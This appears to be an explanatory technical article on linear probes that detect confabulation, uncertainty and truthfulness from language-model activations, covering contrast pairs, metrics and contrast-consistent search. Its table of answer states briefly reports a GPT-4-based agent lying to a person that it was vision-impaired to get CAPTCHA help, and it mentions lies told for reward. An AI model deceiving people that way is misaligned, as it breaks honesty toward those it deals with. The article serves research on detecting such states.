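# Linear Probes for Confabulation and Uncertainty in Language Models: How They Are Built, Labelled and Tested, and What Their Accuracy Shows

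## Activations, linear probes, and the states they are asked to detect

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts something about a neural network's input or behaviour from a weighted sum of the numbers the network computes internally. Researchers train such probes on language models to tell whether a model is recalling a fact, guessing, or confabulating, which means stating a specific answer as fact without stored knowledge to support it.

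The text of an answer often gives little sign of whether it is correct. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. When asked who was Chancellor of West Germany from 1969 to 1974, the model named Konrad Adenauer instead of Willy Brandt, and gave the words of its answer an average probability of about 0.95. Over the whole set, this average was about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for all other replies, with heavy overlap. That difference is too small to be much use, so researchers look at the computation that comes before the answer.

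### How a prompt becomes activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token of the prompt. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, then converts the final vector of the last token into a probability for every token that could come next. The model picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

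Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give the standard description of the middle part. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the running vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in:

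$$h_{\text{after}} = h_{\text{before}} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

At any depth, the residual stream is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation or, in many papers, a "hidden state".

Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers per vector, so a single token yields 29 vectors (one from before the first layer), or 59,392 numbers. Kazei keeps only the vectors from the last prompt token. In these models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token's vectors are the only ones in the prompt that can draw on the whole question. At that point, the model has not yet produced any of its answer.

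An account of factual recall by Geva and colleagues, which *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) takes as its starting point, suggests why activations might differ between remembering and making something up. Given the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", early layers add attributes of Obama to the vectors over his name, attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token, and the upper layers extract "Honolulu". If the name rarely appeared in training, the early layers have little to add and the later layers have less information to use, a difference that a probe could plausibly detect.

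The information a probe looks for need not show up in any single number in the activations. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, and the model would behave exactly as before, so individual coordinates have no special status. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of coordinates. For example, in *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) asked whether there is a direction for the truth or falsehood of a statement, much as others had looked for directions for "basketball" or "West Africa".

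### What a linear probe computes

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of an activation by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. The sign of the score determines the predicted class, and the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$, converts the score to a probability. Labelled examples are used only to set $w$ and $b$, and the language model stays frozen. The simplest way to set $w$ is to subtract one class's average activation from the other's.

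Here is a tiny case with made-up numbers. Suppose activations had three coordinates and a probe for recall had $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and $b = -1$. The prompt "Barack Obama studied in the city of" produces $h = (1.5, 0.5, 1)$ at its last token:

$$2(1.5) - 1(0.5) + 0.5(1) - 1 = 2$$

The score is positive, so the probe's verdict is recall, with probability 0.88. The prompt "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" produces $h = (0.5, 1, 0)$:

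$$2(0.5) - 1(1) + 0.5(0) - 1 = -1$$

That gives a probability of recall of 0.27.

Adding $(1, 2, 0)$ to either activation moves it a long way but doesn't change the verdict, because the first coordinate raises the score by 2 and the second lowers it by 2. The score changes only with movement along $w$, which is why researchers talk about a probe's direction. This is also the method's main weakness, because nothing in the arithmetic ties $w$ to the property the label names. If every recall example in the training set involves a famous person, a direction for fame will fit the labels just as well.

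### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUROC

One of Kazei's probes predicts from an activation whether Qwen3-1.7B is about to refuse a question or answer it wrongly. Its two classes are imbalanced. Of the 549 questions the model failed to answer correctly, it refused 147, saying in effect that it did not know, and gave wrong answers to 402. The probe flagged 122 of the 147 refusals, but it also flagged 33 of the 402 wrong answers as refusals.

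Accuracy is the share of all cases the probe gets right, here (122 + 369) / 549 = 0.894. A baseline that ignores its input and always predicts that the answer is wrong scores 402 / 549 = 0.732, which makes the probe's accuracy less impressive.

Balanced accuracy removes this free ride by working out the success rate within each class and averaging the two. The probe gets 122 / 147 = 0.830 on refusals and 369 / 402 = 0.918 on wrong answers, which averages to 0.874. The constant predictor gets 0 and 1, so 0.5. (Machine-learning researchers call the 0.830 the classifier's "recall" on refusals, which has nothing to do with recalling a fact.)

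Both measures depend on the threshold that separates the classes, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. For example, if two positives score 2.0 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.9 and −1.0, there are four possible pairs. The positive scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.9), so the AUROC is 0.75. Kazei's probe reaches an AUROC of 0.944.

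AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks examples, so a probe with a perfect AUROC can still score every example above zero, and a threshold of zero would then flag them all. The share of a probe's alarms that are false also depends on how often the state occurs in the questions people actually ask.

### Recall, guess, confabulation, refusal and lie

A probe needs labels, but labelling answers only as right or wrong groups very different cases together. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, separate answers that vary arbitrarily between attempts from learned misconceptions, lies told for reward, and failures of reasoning. They argue that calling all of these "hallucination" is unhelpful. Most cases can be distinguished by what supports the answer and how the model presents it.

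| State | What supports the answer | How the model presents it | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | A fact stored in the model's weights | As fact | Asked which European country has fado as its national music, a model answers Portugal on every attempt | Farquhar and colleagues |
| Guess | Weak stored knowledge; the answer may be right by chance | As fact or with a hedge | Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C (right) and sometimes KRAS G12D (wrong) | Farquhar and colleagues |
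| Confabulation | No stored knowledge | As fact | "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" continues with "Portland" | Cheang and colleagues |
| Refusal | Open: the model may or may not have the fact | As lack of knowledge | Asked which Taylor Swift album came out on April 19, 2024, a model replies that "there is no official announcement" | Kazei |
| Lie | Stored knowledge contradicts the answer | As fact | A GPT-4-based agent tells a person that it is vision-impaired, to get help with a CAPTCHA | Marks and Tegmark |

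The boundaries between these categories are less clear than in the table. A guess and a confabulation differ only in how much support the answer has, and support comes in degrees. Farquhar and colleagues themselves classify the sotorasib answers as confabulation. Conversely, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) describe a model that has already generated the words "Tiztoutine has a population of" but was never trained on the figure. It has to finish the sentence with what they call a pure guess. By the two questions above, this is a confabulation, because nothing supports the number and the sentence states it flatly.

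A false answer such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" is harder to classify, because Obama and Chicago often appear together in the training text. Cheang and colleagues call this an associated hallucination and distinguish it from the Brenda Johnston kind, where no such association exists. They counted 1,406 associated hallucinations among LLaMA-3-8B's 8,787 wrong answers, or 16%. Neither recall nor confabulation quite describes these answers, since the model is drawing on something it stored that does not answer the question.

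A false statement on its own doesn't show that the model had the truth available, so probing studies need evidence from outside the statement to label it a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) first checks whether a model answers consistently across related questions, and it treats a robustly consistent answer as a belief that a lie could contradict. The paper acknowledges that whether language models have beliefs at all is still disputed.

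Authors also use the word "confabulation" in at least three ways.

- Some mean any confident wrong answer. Kazei defines confabulation as a reconstruction that the model does not recognise as wrong, but in the experiments every incorrect answer that is not a refusal counts. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, go wider still and include errors that a misleading prompt induces. Given a false claim that one "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 US election, Qwen2.5-7B repeated it with more confidence than it had shown in its answer without the claim.
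- Some mean an answer invented to fill a gap in knowledge, typically about an entity the model does not know. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* is close to this: its definition is an answer given without sufficient knowledge to support it, with inconsistency across samples as the symptom.
- Farquhar and colleagues make the symptom part of the definition. For them a confabulation is wrong and also arbitrary, in that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed.

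These definitions can classify the same answer differently. If Qwen3-1.7B named Adenauer on every attempt, the answer would be a confabulation under Kazei's definition but not under that of Farquhar and colleagues. "Hallucination" covers all three senses and others, including summaries that depart from their source document. Two probes that both "detect confabulation" at 0.9 may therefore be detecting different things, so the first thing to check in any such result is which answers were labelled as confabulations.

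### Early history, 2016 to 2023

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed probes as a general tool for looking inside neural networks. They worked on image classifiers, not language models, and attached a linear classifier to each layer without letting it influence the network. On one image classifier, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell at almost every step, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block.

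Probe accuracy can rise with depth even though a later layer cannot contain more information about the picture than an earlier one, because the information becomes easier for a linear classifier to use. A probe therefore measures how accessible information is as well as whether it is present, so a failed probe does not show that the information is missing. A probe can also do well on features that the network never learned. In a small network for reading handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights cut the probes' error from 8% to 2% before any training.

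Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether a language model could predict if it would answer a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, took the share of correct ones as the target, and trained an extra output at the last token to predict it. They called the prediction P(IK), for "I know". A model with 52 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. They retrained the whole model along with the new output, so the result does not show what a linear probe would detect in frozen activations, although people often cite the work as a forerunner of linear probing.

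P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, is still informative about self-knowledge. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% once the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article. Transfer to other tasks was uneven. After training on trivia alone, the AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on predicting the last word of a passage. AUROC measures how well the probabilities rank the questions, not how accurate the probabilities are. The ranking was better on arithmetic than on trivia, but the probabilities were further off, with a mean squared error of 0.194 against 0.151.

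"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tests whether P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, only tracks how hard a question is in general. It compares two models trained on different data, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions only it got right than on those only the other got right (0.463 against 0.408 for one model, 0.477 against 0.409 for the other). So P(IK) carries some information specific to the model, but not much.

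Azaria and Mitchell used statements instead of questions. They gave language models 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained a classifier on the activations from five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% when it used sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, which suggests that wording alone did not reveal which sentences were true. The classifier had three hidden layers, so it was not a linear probe either. Although the paper is titled "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying", its experiments tested whether the classifier could tell true sentences from false ones, not whether it could detect lying.

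They expected a truth signal because it helps with prediction. For example, after "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is more likely to go on to correct a misconception. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) later showed that this can work in a one-layer toy transformer. When true statements tend to appear alongside other true ones, and false alongside false, the model first memorises individual facts and then learns to separate true from false linearly, which improves its predictions.

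As Marks and Tegmark report, Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's early classifiers failed on statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark got better results with linear probes and simpler, cleaner statements. But they warned that some models may represent something like "close association" instead of truth, which would correlate with truth in statements like "Paris is in France" and anti-correlate with it in statements like "Paris is not in France". Cheang and colleagues later went further, arguing that activations mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored associations, and that when it is, they look much the same whether its answer is true or false.

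## Contrast-pair prompts and the directions they give

A probe trained to detect confabulation may instead learn to detect a prompt's topic or how famous its subject is. To prevent this, researchers can use contrast pairs, which match each prompt on which the model confabulates with one as similar as possible on which it does not. The effects of topic, length and phrasing then mostly cancel.

### From pairs to a score

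The researcher writes $n$ pairs, runs both halves of each through the frozen model, and records the activation at one fixed layer and one fixed token, usually the last token of the prompt. For pair $i$, let $h_i^+$ be the activation from the half meant to induce the state and $h_i^-$ the activation from the other half. The difference of means is

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right) = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

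where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average activations of the two halves. Dividing $v$ by its length gives a direction of length 1, and a new activation $h$ gets its score by projection onto that direction:

$$\hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad s(h) = \hat v\cdot h$$

A common threshold is the score of the midpoint between the two means, $\hat v\cdot(\mu^+ + \mu^-)/2$.

The first formula shows that $v$ depends only on the two averages, so matching the positive and negative prompts differently does not change $v$. Pairing still helps because it makes every topic appear once on each side. Any difference between the halves that all the pairs share stays in $v$, including the wording of the instruction if the halves differ by an instruction.

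An alternative is the first principal component of the pair differences $d_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$, which is the axis along which they are largest overall:

$$u = \arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert = 1}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(u\cdot d_i\right)^2$$

Standard principal component analysis (PCA) first subtracts the average difference, which here can remove the direction of interest. Suppose three pairs have differences $(3,1)$, $(3,-1)$ and $(3,0)$. The formula above gives the first axis, along which all three differences equal 3. Subtracting the average, $(3,0)$, leaves $(0,1)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(0,0)$, so PCA gives the second axis, which is noise. Centring makes sense when nobody knows which half of each pair is the positive one, because the differences then point both ways along the axis of interest. With or without centring, the component's sign is arbitrary, so someone has to decide which end means confabulation.

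Even a well-matched set of pairs leaves two different directions to choose from. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, distinguish the direction that best separates two classes from the direction along which one would have to move an activation to turn one class into the other. Suppose the state moves activations by $+1$ or $-1$ along the first axis, while some unrelated feature of varying strength $c$ moves them along the diagonal:

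$$h^+ = (1+c,\ c), \qquad h^- = (-1+c,\ c)$$

Every pair difference is $(2,0)$, so the difference of means points along the first axis. But on that axis a positive example with $c=-1.5$ scores $-0.5$ and a negative one with $c=1.5$ scores $+0.5$, so the positive example scores lower. The direction $(1,-1)$ cancels $c$ and gives $+1$ for every positive example and $-1$ for every negative one. Fitting a classifier to the labels, for example by logistic regression, favours directions like this that separate the two classes. The difference of means is the natural direction to add to activations when steering.

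### Instructions and self-descriptions

The simplest way to get two states from one question is to put a different instruction before it in each prompt. One prompt in the pair might tell the model to answer only from facts it remembers, and the other might tell it to invent a plausible answer.

Chen and colleagues derive persona vectors from contrast-pair prompts. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait, such as hallucination. One set of system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) calls for the trait and another calls for the model to avoid it. The vector is the difference between the mean activations under the two sets, taken at the layer where adding the vector changes behaviour most. Projecting the activation at the last prompt token onto this vector predicts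 how strongly the reply will show the trait. This prediction is most useful when the system prompt stays the same. If system prompts vary in how much they encourage hallucination, a projection that only reflects the instruction will also predict the reply.

In a related design, the prompt describes the model or its situation. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, placed each of two opposed framings before the same question and trained a logistic regression probe at each layer to identify which framing the model had received. They used six kinds of framing, with 200 pairs for each. The table paraphrases the framings and gives the accuracy at the best layer for three sizes of the open Qwen3 model, where 0.50 is chance.

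| Dimension | One half | Other half | 0.6B | 14B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | The answer will be scored | A friend asks casually | 0.71 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Self-assessed capability | You are an expert in mathematics | You are a small, error-prone model | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Perceived risk | Errors have consequences | This is only practice | 0.66 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Computational effort | Answer at once | Take time and show the reasoning | 0.68 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
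| Audience expertise | Explain to a PhD researcher | Explain to a small child | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Intentionality | Be precise and factual | Explore creatively | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The second row describes the model itself, while the others describe the situation or are plain instructions. Llama-4-Scout, a model from another family, averaged 0.74 but fell to 0.43 on audience expertise.

The framings change what the models write. On one question about a Martian meteorite, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 produced 5,927 tokens for the PhD researcher and 784 for the child. It is less clear what the probes detect, because the prompt itself contains the framing. In the 30B model, the effort probe already scored 1.00 after the first layer. That is probably too early for the model to have decided how much effort to make, so the probe is more likely detecting words such as "answer immediately".

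Li and colleagues use a transfer test to argue that their probes don't rely on this kind of shortcut. Probes trained on mathematics and general-knowledge questions reached a mean accuracy of 81% in the Qwen models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. This result rules out a probe that depends on the format of the mathematics problems. But the SimpleQA prompts used the same framing templates as the training prompts, so a probe that detects the framing would transfer just as well.

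The capability row is easy to mistake for a contrast in uncertainty because its prompts make claims about the model's reliability, such as that it is small and often wrong. These pairs do not vary whether the model has the fact that a particular question asks for.

### Real and invented entities

Contrasting prompts can also be made without instructions, by changing what the question is about. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, wrote ordinary questions about named things, some real and some invented. For example, they asked for the purpose of the protein insulin, which is real, and for a definition of "Brindish", an invented English word. The questions cover eight categories: English words, French words, celebrities, airports, medicine, law, proteins and culture. Llama-3-8B listed headaches, facial pain and numbness in the limbs when asked for the early signs of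 "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", which does not exist.

They took the activation at the last prompt token in layer 14, reduced it to two dimensions with sparse PCA (a version of PCA in which each component uses few coordinates), and trained a simple classifier on the result. They then tested whether a classifier trained on one category could separate real from invented entities in the others. Training on celebrities alone gave 95.8% on all the other categories together, and training on proteins gave 93.9%. Training on medical questions gave 51.2%, which is chance, yet classifiers trained on the other seven categories got 92.5% on the medical questions. So the activations for medical questions do distinguish real from invented entities, but they evidently vary most along other directions, and sparse PCA kept those directions because it doesn't use the labels.

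For steering, Ardoin and colleagues averaged each group in the reduced space and mapped the difference between the averages back to the full space. They found that steering with this direction made the model's output incoherent less often than steering with the plain difference of means, for the same reduction in confabulation.

The labels here come from the prompts. A model asked about an invented celebrity may make up a biography or say it has never heard of the person, but the prompt gets the same label either way. A score of 95.8% therefore measures accuracy at telling real entities from invented ones, and a probe could reach it without distinguishing confabulation from refusal.

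As a control, the researchers trained the classifier on questions that need no knowledge of the entity, such as what the last letter of "Marie Curie" is. This classifier was close to random on the original questions. They conclude that the method picks up the model's response to a demand for facts, and not merely whether it recognises the name. The control seems to support only part of this conclusion. It suggests that the signal at the last token depends on whether the question requires knowledge of the entity, but it doesn't show that the signal tracks what the model then does when it lacks that knowledge.

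### Memory or supplied text

A third design keeps the model from answering out of the wrong source. Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, built a dataset called AttriWiki from Wikipedia passages. Their pipeline goes through four steps:

1. It picks up to three named entities from a passage.
2. It tests whether the model can produce each name without reading it, in three ways: a dialogue in which Alice has forgotten the name and Bob supplies it, a plain question, and the passage cut off just before the name. One success is enough to count the entity as known.
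3. If the model knows the entity, another model rewrites the passage to remove every mention of it, so the answer has to come from memory. If the model doesn't know it, the name stays in and a different entity comes out.
4. It adds a sentence for the model to complete. For a passage about *Frankenstein*, this could be "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named".

This produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Scores are macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms within each class and averages the classes. A linear probe on a weighted blend of layers reached 0.91 to 0.92 at the first generated token and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the answer, while classifiers given only the text reached 0.65 to 0.68. Without retraining, the same kind of probe was between 94% and 99.9% accurate on two outside question sets, one with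 a passage and one without.

Because of the third step, every "memory" example concerns an entity the model knows and every "supplied text" example concerns one it does not, so a probe for familiarity would fit the labels perfectly. Boer and colleagues tested for this with questions that the model could answer either from memory or from the passage. A familiarity probe should label those answers as memory, but theirs labelled 87.1% of them as coming from the passage. When the passage was irrelevant, the probe labelled 92% of answers as memory, so it was not just detecting that a passage was present. Accuracy dropped to 72.4% when an irrelevant passage happened to contain the answer, so some of the signal probably comes from the answer appearing in the prompt.

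AttriWiki has no class for an answer that comes from neither the passage nor the model's memory. Answers to the outside questions without a passage all count as memory, on the assumption that they could not have come from anywhere else, even if the model made them up. A high "memory" score from this probe therefore does not rule out confabulation.

### A changed detail in the question

The most tightly matched pairs of all come from Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, who changed a few words of a short problem so that it became uncertain. They wrote twelve pairs for each of four kinds of uncertainty:

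- **Ambiguity.** There are two vans of different capacity, and "it" was loaded to three quarters. In the matched version, "the morning van" was.
- **Incompleteness.** A shipment's handling charge "was never recorded". In the matched version, it was 85 pounds.
- **Conflicting evidence.** Two documents of equal standing give different opening balances for an account. In the matched version, they agree.
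- **General uncertainty.** According to its tag, a kitten weighs 9 kilograms. In the matched version, it weighs 4.

None of the prompts contains words such as "ambiguous" or "uncertain". For each kind of prompt, the difference of means in Qwen3.5-27B gave a direction, which was translated into words by estimating which vocabulary items it makes the model more likely to output. For the ambiguity direction, "ambiguous" ranked second and "ambiguity" fifth out of 248,320 items. The direction for conflicting evidence gave "controversial" and "contentious", and the one for incompleteness gave "cannot" and "unable to" in several languages.

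Twelve pairs is very few for a vector with thousands of coordinates, so Braun and colleagues compared their four directions with random ones. The best-matching word for a random direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.06 (where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), compared with 0.093 to 0.122 for the four real directions. These similarities are small but well above those of the random directions, which also matched no meaningful words. So few pairs are presumably enough because the prompts in each pair are closely matched, leaving few unrelated differences for averaging to remove.

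There are two reasons for caution. First, for the first three kinds, the researchers recorded the activation at the marker that ends the model's written reasoning. They had kept the vocabulary of uncertainty out of the prompts, but the model could have used it in its reasoning, and then the direction would partly reflect words already in the text. Second, the kitten problem is labelled as uncertain, but the question is how much the kitten weighs, and the tag gives the answer. The direction decoded to "dubious", "suspicious", "bizarre" and "prank", which looks like a response to an implausible claim rather than a model being unsure of its answer.

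The directions for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence also overlap, with cosines between 0.51 and 0.65. The shared part could be uncertainty in general or just the fact that something is wrong with the problem. Braun and colleagues used the pairs to check their categories but built their uncertainty score from word lists, so there is no detection accuracy for these four directions.

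### Instructed and spontaneous states

A model told to make something up may well have the right answer stored and avoid giving it, whereas a model that confabulates unprompted has no right answer to avoid. But even if the two internal states were identical, a probe built from instructions to fabricate could still miss unprompted confabulation.

Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first is the state the researcher cares about, and the second reflects the wording of the instruction. Prompts that tell the model to make something up have a mean activation of $(2,3)$, and prompts that tell it to recall have a mean of $(0,0)$. The difference of means is $(2,3)$, with length $\sqrt{13}\approx 3.61$, so

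$$\hat v = (0.555,\ 0.832)$$

The midpoint between the means is $(1, 1.5)$, and the threshold is its score:

$$0.555(1) + 0.832(1.5) = 1.80$$

Now the model confabulates on an ordinary question. The state is fully present, but no one gave the instruction, so the activation is $(2,0)$:

$$0.555(2) + 0.832(0) = 1.11$$

That is below 1.80, so the probe misses it. The problem does not appear on the training prompts, because the two classes score far apart there, at 3.61 and 0.

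The spontaneous confabulation still scores higher than recall, at 1.11 versus 0. If every example scored like these two, the AUROC would be 1.0, yet the probe would detect no confabulations at its original threshold. Using a few spontaneous examples to reset the threshold to about 0.55 could fix this.

That fix fails when the wording varies independently of the state. Suppose a user asks for a creative, playful answer to a question whose answer the model can easily recall. The wording resembles the instruction, but the state is recall, so the activation is $(0,3)$, which scores 2.50. The probe wrongly flags this recall as confabulation and ranks it above a real confabulation. Changing the threshold can't change that ranking, so the probe needs a different direction.

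Rewriting the instruction in many ways helps a little because it averages out the quirks of each phrasing, but it doesn't remove what all the phrasings share, which is a request to invent something. A better design uses both the instruction to invent and the instruction to recall with known and unknown facts. Comparing known with unknown facts under the same instruction then removes the effect of the wording. Ardoin and colleagues do this in the simplest way, by using no such instruction in either half of the contrast, but the names in their questions introduce a new confound.

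### Contrast-consistent search

All the methods so far need someone to decide in advance which half of a pair is which. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to remove this requirement. They worried that a probe trained on human labels can learn only what humans believe, which is a problem when a model encodes facts its evaluators don't know. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction that has the logical consistency expected of truth, without using labels for which statements are true.

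Each pair consists of one question with both possible answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two is true, and the method doesn't know which. The obvious difference between the halves is the last word, so Burns and colleagues subtract the mean of all "Yes" activations from the "Yes" half and the mean of all "No" activations from the "No" half. They then train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true, $p^+$ for the "Yes" half and $p^-$ for the "No" half, by minimising

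$$L = \underbrace{\left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\left(p^+,\ p^-\right)^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

averaged over all pairs. The first term asks the two probabilities to add up to 1. On its own, a probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term asks for one of the two to be close to zero. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$. One that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and one that calls both halves true at 0.9 has a loss of $0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45$.

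To answer a question, the method averages $p^+$ and $1-p^-$ and outputs "Yes" if the average is above 0.5. The loss does not determine which end of the direction corresponds to true, so Burns and colleagues scored both assignments and kept the better one.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets, and left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the data. CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their bias towards particular answers, and a logistic regression probe trained on the true labels gave 83.7%.

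Starting the prompt with several wrongly answered questions, meant to induce more wrong answers, lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% when it answered directly. The accuracy of CCS on the same model's activations rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS was designed to find this kind of gap between what a model has stored and what it outputs. However, the evidence comes from one model, because the prefix did not lower the accuracy of most of the others.

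The confidence term in the CCS loss is awkward for detecting confabulation. It penalises a probe for giving 0.5 to both halves of a contrast pair, even when the model has no information about the answer and 0.5 is the right output.

### Why arbitrary features satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (a different paper from the one on semantic entropy, with the same first author), proved that the loss does not single out knowledge. Their first theorem takes any yes-or-no property of a question whatever, such as whether it contains the letter "q". Let $h(q)$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it does not, and consider a probe that outputs

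$$p^+ = h(q), \qquad p^- = 1 - h(q)$$

The consistency term is $[h - (1-(1-h))]^2 = 0$. The confidence term is $\min(h, 1-h)^2 = 0$, since either $h$ or $1-h$ is always zero. The loss is therefore zero, its minimum, and the averaged prediction is exactly $h(q)$. This probe detects the letter "q" perfectly, and a probe that detects truth could not achieve a lower CCS loss.

The second theorem covers probes with outputs between 0 and 1. It shows that any trained probe can be changed to predict any property without changing its loss, provided the loss's confidence term treats 0 and 1 alike. The original term does not, but a corrected version does. The change replaces $p^+$ with $1-p^+$ and $p^-$ with $1-p^-$ on each question where the probe's verdict disagrees with the property. This only flips the sign of $p^+ + p^- - 1$, so its square stays the same, as does the corrected confidence term.

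These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. The argument therefore depends largely on their experiments. They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. With some random starting points, CCS instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

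It may seem odd that this is possible, since both halves of any pair end in the same added word. The explanation lies in how CCS makes its prediction. The average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$ is above 0.5 exactly when $p^+ > p^-$, and for a linear probe with weights $\theta$ that means

$$\theta\cdot\left(h^+ - h^-\right) > 0$$

where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the normalised activations. The probe sees only the pair difference. To detect "Banana", it needs the difference between the "positive" and "negative" halves to point one way when the prompt ends in "Banana" and the other way when it ends in "Shed". The experiment implies that Chinchilla's activations do contain such a combination, strongly enough to drown out the reviews.

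A less artificial version inserted a fictional expert's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", chosen at random to be positive or negative. CCS, PCA and a standard clustering method all learned to predict Alice's opinion and predicted the reviews' actual sentiment poorly. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's general attitude once, in the same words for every question, and almost half of the CCS probes still predicted her opinion on the questions where that attitude was relevant. This result is more worrying for anyone who wants to find out what a model knows, because a character's beliefs are as consistent under negation as knowledge is, so no consistency test of this kind can distinguish them.

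### Replies and repairs

The most informative reply so far comes from Schouten and Bloem, who analysed the parts of the CCS loss. They ran ordinary CCS on Llama-2-7B from 30 random starting points per dataset. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on simple statements about cities and comparisons of numbers, but only 54% on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another. On some datasets where accuracy fell between these extremes, the result depended heavily on the starting point.

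They then trained CCS with one loss term at a time on five datasets where it had worked well. Accuracy was 81% to 100% with only the confidence term and 60% to 70% with only the consistency term, which expresses the logical rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

Their explanation is that consistency is easy to achieve along directions where activations hardly vary. If every activation scores close to zero, every probability is close to 0.5, and the two halves add up to 1 without carrying any information. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions with large variation, and in well-made contrast pairs the feature that differs between the halves is often among those that vary most. This fits the objection that CCS finds whatever is prominent. It also fits an earlier calculation by Emmons, which Farquhar and colleagues cite, that the first principal component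 of the pair differences does 97% to 98% as well as CCS on the original benchmarks.

But the consistency requirement can matter. When Schouten and Bloem read the activation at the full stop after the answer, instead of at the answer itself, the principal-component method dropped to 51% on the statements about cities, while CCS stayed at 98%. They propose requiring *relative* consistency, which means that the sum of the two halves should vary little along a direction compared with how much the activations vary along it in general. This is an eigenvalue problem that can be solved exactly, with no random starting point, and the solution matched CCS on most of the datasets they compared. The eigenvalues also show whether a dataset isolates one contrasting feature or several, and there were several in the datasets where CCS had been unreliable.

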